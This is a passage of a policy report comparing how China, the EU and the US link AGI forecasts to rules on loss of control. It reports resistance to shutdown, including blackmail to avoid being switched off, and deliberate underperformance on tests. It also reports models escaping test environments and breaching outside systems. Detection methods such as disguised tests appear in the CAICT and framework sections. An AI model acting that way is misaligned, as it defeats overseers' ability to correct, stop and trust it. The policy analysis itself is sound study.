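The nearest substitute for a survey comparing expected dates across the three regions is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 but deliberately did not ask for dates. O'Donovan and colleagues object that forecasting surveys treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide how uncertain the field is. They emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and the questionnaire was in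 English. Among respondents who named the country where they worked, 29 percent (roughly 1,100 people) were in the European Union, 25 percent in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 8 percent (roughly 300 people) in China.

The survey also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining it. 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or the alignment of AI with human values as their greatest worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The first result is in the direction that the forecast explanation predicts, but about 95 percent of the people who thought AGI inevitable worried most about something else. Across the whole sample, the most common worries were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. Researchers can evidently believe that AGI is coming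 and still have the same priorities as people who write rules for deployed products.

O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in Britain and the rest. This is modest evidence against large national differences, but the comparison covers only one European country and does not include expected dates.

Interviews suggest that some Chinese and European researchers are more skeptical than their counterparts in Silicon Valley. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo did not believe in an intelligence explosion, a sudden acceleration after AI begins to do AI research, and that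 Chinese companies mainly wanted to use AI to make money. Other participants reported similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom. Field and colleagues call these international comparisons speculative, and 25 interviews are too few to establish them. Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion could also still expect AGI in the 2030s.

Chinese laboratory heads have spoken publicly about AGI. In July 2024, Wen Gao called it a distant possibility but gave no year or probability, and Tang Jie's remark in 2026 was more about how AGI might arrive than when. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, was more specific, but he does not head a laboratory and was predicting only when AI would match his own work. Even a complete collection of such individual statements, each made for a particular audience, would overrepresent people with a product to sell or a policy to promote, and it could not provide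 a median expected date for China.

Public caution makes such statements even harder to use. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, by a regular participant in dialogues between Chinese, American and European experts, describes how people in the United States discuss and model the arrival of AGI almost daily. Official Chinese statements tend to be more cautious. A Chinese scientist who privately expects AGI by 2032 may therefore have good reason not to give a date publicly, so silence cannot be counted as a late forecast. People who expect superintelligence to be far off may also still worry about it. One speaker in MIRI's collection of Chinese warnings discusses superintelligence as a long-term matter and warns that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction.

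### Companies and universities

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, views differed most between companies and universities. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

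Participants disagreed about the cause. Some who worked at the companies said they had watched AI improve firsthand and had seen earlier objections fail. They also acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for company jobs. More skeptical participants pointed out that companies need to impress investors and benefit from exaggeration, whereas academic culture rewards criticism.

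Skepticism is common among academics in America too. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, about two thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were from North America. A Chinese official who heard only from this group would conclude that American experts doubt the approach American companies have spent most of their money on.

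The Chinese and American governments could still hear different forecasts even if researchers in the two countries agree overall. Sheehan says academics carry more weight in Chinese policy, while company executives carry more weight in the American debate. Suppose that academics in both countries expect AGI around 2050 and company researchers in both expect it around 2032. Chinese officials would then hear mostly late dates and American officials mostly early ones. Surveys of conference authors would miss this difference because they don't measure which researchers officials listen to.

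## Chinese rules and safety frameworks, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, an expert committee of China's Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to Sheehan. The norms were advisory, and the binding rules that followed dealt with AI content. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI development could end in human extinction.

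Some of the main documents since then bind developers and others mention loss of control, but none does both. Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 come closest.

| Document | Binding? | What it says about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | No | People should always control AI |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023) | Yes | Nothing |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Nothing |
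| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | No | Future AI might compete with humans for control |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | It might follow a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Chatbot security standard, November 2025 | Recommended, but supports filing | Not among its 31 risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines from the regulator | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk |
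| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend |

### The binding rules

The CAC, China's internet regulator, drafted its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before ChatGPT appeared. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended the same approach to chatbots and image generators. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and leave out models that a company is still developing or uses only in-house. Regulators can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

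Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. Even this fairly simple rule is hard to enforce. In a 2026 report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, says that short-video platforms still carry a lot of unlabelled AI content, partly because detecting the hidden markers is inaccurate and expensive. The markers often disappear when people compress, edit or repost a file.

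China also regulates harm from products in use. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organization Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes new rules on AI companions. The rules still encourage companion services in principle.

The May 2026 guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, go further. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behavior by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so the term could cover an office agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its operator. The duty to improve also has no threshold that a model can fail, unlike the chatbot standard, which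 has a 90 percent pass mark.

### How a developer gets a chatbot approved

CAICT's report and the chatbot standard together describe most of what a company does before and after launch. The law requires filing, security assessment and labelling, while CAICT recommends much of the technical work as a way to meet those requirements.

1. **Screen the training data.** The company checks where its data comes from, rejects sources that carry legal or ethical risks, and removes violent, discriminatory or politically sensitive material. It also trains and supervises the people who label the data.
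2. **Train the model to answer safely.** Developers show it examples of good answers, then pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that it learns the difference. A small, well-chosen set of questions can be enough to adapt a model to a particular use.
3. **Test the answers.** The company runs the chatbot standard's tests for the 31 listed risks and for refusals.
4. **Complete the security assessment and file with the CAC.** Both must happen before the service opens to the public.
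5. **Label the output,** both visibly and in the file.
6. **Keep checking after launch.** The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, including two in 2025 against misuse of AI and problems with platforms' algorithms.

Under this process, a company can launch a chatbot without testing for loss of control, including whether the model would resist being shut down. The report from CAICT, a state think tank, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid being switched off. It suggests ways to catch such behavior, such as hiding from a model whether it is being tested, disguising a test as a routine task, and monitoring the model's written reasoning. It credits these methods mainly to Western groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research.

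### Three frameworks in three years

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. For the third version, the committee brought in an internet policy academy, research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centers, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice.

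**Version 1.0 (September 2024)** of China's AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control as a future possibility. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published in English by SESEC, a European standards project in China, says the framework's purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping launched that initiative in October 2023 with a call to keep AI under human control, which echoed the 2021 norms. The framework divided risks into those inherent in AI and those arising from its use. They included an AI "attempting to seize control from humans", as China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) puts it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this first version to a "declaration" that set out goals and principles.

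Version 2.0 of the framework (September 2025) made loss of control more prominent. Besides the scenario of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, it added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote that the framework was also meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets the document as a roadmap for future standards that showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

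**Version 3.0 (September 2026)** of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* describes disobedient models as a present problem. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Other models performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework warns that such behavior makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

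Loss of control now appears in several categories of the list of risks. Models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions are listed as flaws in the technology itself, and agents that launch cyberattacks without being asked are listed as a risk of use. AI that escapes human control altogether is listed under wider effects on society, alongside damage to ethics and social structure.

The framework comes closest to a forecast in its preface, which states that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimize by themselves and recursively improve. The preface adds that whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control "requires attention and vigilance", but it gives no dates. Thorbecke notes that China also published the framework in English, clearly with Western readers in mind, so the warning may be partly diplomatic.

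The recommendations are milder than the warnings. Promoting innovation is the "first priority", and regulators should give companies room to make and correct mistakes in supervised trials. The principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and another passage calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. The most practical addition is an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

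Much of the wording on loss of control comes from the top of the Party. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the translation that MIRI quotes. Two months later, the framework repeated this list and the words that followed it in the speech, about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The wording can therefore be traced to a political instruction. Forecasts may have influenced the speech, but no comparable evidence links the text to an expected date for AGI.

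### Has any of it become compulsory?

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains that Version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. That could make it risky for a company to ignore the framework, because the agency that guided the drafting also handles the filing of chatbots.

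Later documents have developed parts of the frameworks into more detailed guidance, but none requires developers to test for loss of control. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, a legal revision recognized the importance of AI without creating new binding obligations for developers. TC260 also produced a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats. It deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

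A general AI law could change this. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. AI Safety in China describes an essay by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of two groups of scholars that have written model laws. Zhou wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would be a real loss-of-control rule that applies before release. He concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

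In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on drafts written by experts. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave probably the best short description of the government's position: it had raised the safety of advanced AI as an issue to consider but had not reached a conclusion.

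### A minister's essay and a Party journal's warning

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his essay on 13 September 2026, the day before framework 3.0 came out. He put political security first among AI risks and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious dangers to China's critical infrastructure. He focused mainly on what hostile people could do with AI, whereas the framework also described models that act against their operators' instructions.

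Chen and the framework's drafters had access to the same news about AI progress and published within a day of each other. Their different jobs can explain why their emphasis differs, but expected AI timelines cannot, unless the ministry and the standards committee hold very different private forecasts.

The *Qiushi* warning about human survival appeared on 16 November in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that, during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect.

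Readers disagree about how much this matters. Thibodeau reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, while others may see it as only the journal's own view. The key term is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI that keeps improving itself.

On 27 November the journal's website ran *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article on the challenges of AI governance that repeated the warning word for word. This strengthens the case for treating the essay as a signal, because an editor who regretted the original would be unlikely to repeat it. It seems safe to conclude that Chinese officials and scholars can now discuss human extinction in approved language.

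It is much less clear whether policy will change. The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives at least as much attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI. The recommendations, which the website reissued as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), include red lines and the monitoring and response systems listed in Xi's speech. They also call for governments to leave industry room to experiment, and do not call for slower development.

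Because rival blocs are unlikely to agree on much soon, the essay recommends building trust through less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a slow approach to a risk to human survival, and someone who expected an intelligence explosion within two years would probably not begin with climate warnings. But the essay's stated reason for this order is political, so the order is not evidence that its author expects the explosion to be far off.

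### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists most worried about loss of control have an official platform in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its leaders launched alongside the Paris AI summit. It mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues found that the association is centered at Tsinghua University and lists the university's address and telephone number as its own. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

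Unlike Britain's institute, which tests models itself, the Chinese association leaves testing to its members, several of which do it. They test for content that the government considers harmful to the country's image and for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The arrangement lets concerned experts keep their posts and gain influence, but it gives none of them authority over Chinese developers.

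In November 2025 another expert group, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, published a report that raised the possibility of losing control of AI as it approaches superintelligence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. But the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

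### Where forecasts fit the Chinese record

In November 2025 CAICT, one of the association's members, published a report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It judged that loss of control over AGI would be extremely severe but was unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was immature. It therefore gave the risk "medium-low priority" and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it considered less severe but likely.

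CAICT's ranking is the clearest direct support for the forecast explanation in any of the Chinese documents, because CAICT is influential and gives low near-term likelihood as a reason for the ranking. But this is a questionable way to rank a catastrophe. If data leaks happen every year and losing control of AI would do a million times as much harm, loss of control has the lower expected harm only if its yearly chance is less than one in a million. CAICT evidently gave near-term likelihood much more weight than expected harm alone would justify, as officials with limited budgets often do.

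The ranking is limited evidence about rules. CAICT published it more than three years after China began to regulate recommendation algorithms, so it cannot have caused the early focus on content. "Low near-term likelihood" may also combine two beliefs, that AGI will not arrive soon and that people would probably keep control of it if it did. The same report gave detailed results for 15 Chinese coding models. People without expertise obtained working attack code from them in about a third of attempts. CAICT could measure that danger, and the ease of testing may have influenced its priorities as much as any expected date for AGI.

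Some Chinese executives think the danger will reach their own companies later than American ones. In 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". A government that shared his view could expect AGI soon and still see little reason to burden its own industry with safety rules. Its decision would then depend on how far behind the frontier it expected China to be, which a survey of expected AGI dates does not measure.

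Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy since 2017 has swung between control and growth as leaders' view of the country's technological and economic position has changed. This fits the political explanation better than the forecast explanation, because leaders who expected AGI by the same date could set strict rules when they felt confident and loose ones when they thought China was behind.

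The evidence from the frameworks does not fit easily with a simple version of the forecast explanation, in which a nearer danger leads directly to stricter duties. Between 2024 and 2026 the frameworks went from describing loss of control as a future possibility to describing it as behavior that models already show, and the latest version added that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress. Yet by early December 2026 the binding rules had changed only slightly, through the guidelines on agents. Laws take longer to write than frameworks, so the lag does not refute the explanation. A general AI law with a power like the one Zhou proposes would support it. A law that left loss of control to voluntary guidance would suggest that Chinese officials can take the danger seriously, even expect it soon, and still choose not to bind their developers.

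## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use, in the tradition of product-safety law. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 kept this structure and added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, regardless of how their customers use them. Neither the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, nor the legal system changed in between, so neither can easily explain the addition.

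The simplest explanation for the Act's rules on general-purpose models is ChatGPT. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, writes that the Act was at first meant to cover only applications, and that the chatbot's success after its release in 2022 led policymakers to cover the underlying language models. Rules based on a product's intended use did not fit those models, and legislators had equal reason to fix that whether they expected AGI in 2030 or 2100. This explains well the duties that apply to every such model, which Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It doesn't explain why the most capable models carry further duties, or why some of those concern loss of control.

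### A threshold instead of a date

The further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced abilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for language models is

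C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion adjustable values would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

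People who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2080 can both vote for a rule of this kind, because its duties begin only when a large enough model exists. Support for the Act is therefore poor evidence of when its supporters expected AGI.

The threshold involved a guess about how fast training would grow, and it soon became outdated. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. By July 2025, estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and the experts urged the Commission to update it.

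The Act's clearest reference to loss of control is in *Recital 110*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose without creating duties. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" but gives no date for advanced AI. The stated reason for including this risk is that "international approaches" had already identified it, along with deliberate misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The recital also covers illegal, false and discriminatory content.

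### How a company assesses loss of control

The code of practice, published in July 2025, cites Recital 110 as a basis for the four risks that companies must always assess, including loss of control.

For loss of control, a company first writes scenarios, such as one in which a model deceives its testers and copies itself to an outside computer. It gathers evidence from sources such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts of computing power, and then tests the model. It uses the evidence and test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

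The company compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have understated the model's abilities or someone may later get around its safeguards. It may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

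The company itself defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable. By the time of release, it must give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but it doesn't need the office's permission to release the model.

The code requires companies to forecast when their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached. This requirement always applies to the four mandatory risks, which include loss of control. For other risks, a company may use a different test if tiers are unsuitable, and it then does not have to make a forecast. The AI Office receives the forecasts in full, while the public may see only a summary of the document that contains them. Commission officials may therefore know more about when developers expect dangerous abilities than anyone could learn from a public survey.

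The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

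The code gives companies less time to report an escaped model than a death. This loss-of-control rule has a measurable deadline, which China's guidelines on agents lack.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

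The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. Its *General FAQ* (2025) explains that companies that have not signed are expected to justify their own measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the code. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

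### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct failures, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

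New labelling rules took effect on the same day. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and those who publish deepfakes must label them visibly. These rules closely resemble China's. The EU now regulates both content and loss of control, so the main hypothesis is wrong if it means that one kind of rule must displace the other.

The two kinds of rule compete for staff. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of the organization SaferAI told her that the office should concentrate on the most capable models and not neglect loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. But Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources only on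 cyberattacks and loss of control. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped that the office would avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. In these remarks, all three discussed which harms deserve attention, and none mentioned when AGI might arrive.

The first cases concern developers' control over their models. In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible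 for technology, said the first requests to leading developers included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

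### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Any investigation will have to address the exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company puts them on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the law doesn't cover the tests in which the incidents happened.

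The opposing argument relies on other parts of the Act. Its recitals call for providers to assess risks and secure their models throughout a model's life. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the first large training run, long before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

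The two positions could be compatible if a company's earlier conduct counts once it sells the model. That reading would still exclude a dangerous model that a company builds and uses privately but never sells. The outcome may also depend on whether the models involved were already on sale during the tests, since the exemption covers only work before a model reaches the market.

A separate exemption, for AI systems rather than models, does not cover tests in "real-world conditions". *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the phrase means temporary tests outside the laboratory that involve human participants and need official approval. This description is a poor fit for an accidental escape in which a model reaches other companies' computers.

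If the lawyers who favor a broad exemption are right, Europe's main loss-of-control duties would have little force during development, when a developer is most likely to discover that it cannot control a model. The code's instructions to assess models during development would then depend largely on the signatories' own promises.

### From 2050 to "next year"

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen described how the Commission's expectations about AI had changed (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). In the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

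The EU designed that budget in 2019 and 2020, shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act. If her account is accurate, the dates match the hypothesis well, because the Commission expected human-like reasoning around 2050 when it proposed a law about products, and had moved that expectation to 2026 by the time it endorsed a code that covers loss of control.

However, the speech is weak evidence that one change caused the other. Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget, and a dramatic contrast helped her case. She did not say that the officials who drafted the AI Act relied on the 2050 date. The duties for general-purpose models also became law in August 2024, nine months before the speech. ChatGPT could have changed both the Commission's forecast and its rules.

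She had been more cautious at the Paris AI summit three months earlier, where, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she attributed the one-year forecast to "some" people. She said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety but that this one was about action. So even there, a very short timeline did not lead her to call for stricter rules.

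More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the May forecast, RTÉ reported, and by mid-November 2025 their letter had over 200 signatures. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties said she had relied on statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to The National (2025). Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission leans on American technology executives in making AI policy. AI's rapid progress in 2026 has made the forecast look less far-fetched, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague to judge right or wrong.

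If the critics are right, company forecasts do influence the EU, though perhaps its spending and industrial policy more than its safety rules. The AI Office's first expert forum on frontier AI, held in April 2026, is consistent with this. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, members assessed where AI was heading and advised on how Europe could build frontier models or secure access to them.

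### A drafter who argued from a forecast

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the code as part of the group responsible for reducing risks, gave short timelines as a reason for strict safeguards. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, he says that AGI timelines "are getting shorter" and that security measures must be ready for the models of the next one to three years. He calls loss of human control "the elephant in the room" and wants developers to treat AI systems as possible insider threats that might copy themselves and escape oversight. The published code includes AI models in its definition of insider threats.

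Bengio made the forecast and also proposed a loss-of-control measure, and his idea appears in the final text. But he was also worried because models had already tried to avoid replacement or pretended to share their trainers' aims, so his beliefs about control mattered as well as the dates he expected. His forecast also did not settle how strict the measure should be. The group asked for the third of RAND's five security levels and met some resistance even to that. Bengio explained that the higher levels would need new research. Because the Act already required companies to reduce systemic risks, his argument can help explain what the code demands but not why Europe has such a code.

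The Commission seems to have done little forecasting at the time. The experts who led work on the safety chapter complained in their July 2025 statement that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Parliament or national governments may have had forecasts, but the office that would enforce the rules was not organized around an expected AI timeline.

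The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has since hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The Act also gave the Commission a scientific panel, which now has 60 members, including Bengio. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission.

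The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-led the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on losing control of AI, a subject missing from the conference's official summaries. His panel's duties in Brussels include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, and the office can investigate and fine developers. His warnings can therefore have very different effects at the conference and in Brussels, even though his timeline is the same.

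## US federal policy and state laws

By early December 2026, early AGI forecasts had not led the federal government to adopt strict rules on loss of control. Officials in Washington hear some of the earliest forecasts anywhere. National security professionals surveyed in 2026, for instance, had a median date of 2032. Yet the federal government had repealed its main rule and replaced it with voluntary arrangements, while three states had passed laws of their own.

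### A federal rule that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set duties for developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing its dangerous abilities.

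The duties first applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection against theft of the model and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release the model. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

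Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The plan also acknowledged how little people understand about the inner workings of frontier models. It recommended a government research program on interpreting and controlling them, but placed no duty on developers.

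### Advisers who rejected imminent AGI

In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He wrote that the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialized.

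Sacks's evidence is more relevant to whether one company will dominate than to when AGI will arrive. Five companies could reach AGI within a few months of one another, and each could then lose control of its system. His colleague Sriram Krishnan did address timing, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". That overstated what anyone could know in 2025, because a disappointing model can make an early date less likely but cannot disprove a forecast that AGI has a one in four chance of arriving by 2028.

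Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks concluded competition among five major American companies was working. He called the situation "Goldilocks" and good for America's chances in the AI race, but allowed that it "could change". Fortune (January 2026) described him as equating calls for better safety infrastructure with willfully giving up the race.

The timing suggests that these forecasts did not produce the policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order seven months before the two posts and published his Action Plan a few weeks before them. The advisers' view of AGI may have helped them defend a light approach to regulation, but the administration had already adopted that approach.

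### "Super intelligence" without a slowdown

By 2026 the administration was treating frontier models as a security concern. Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process for examining them before release:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
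3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

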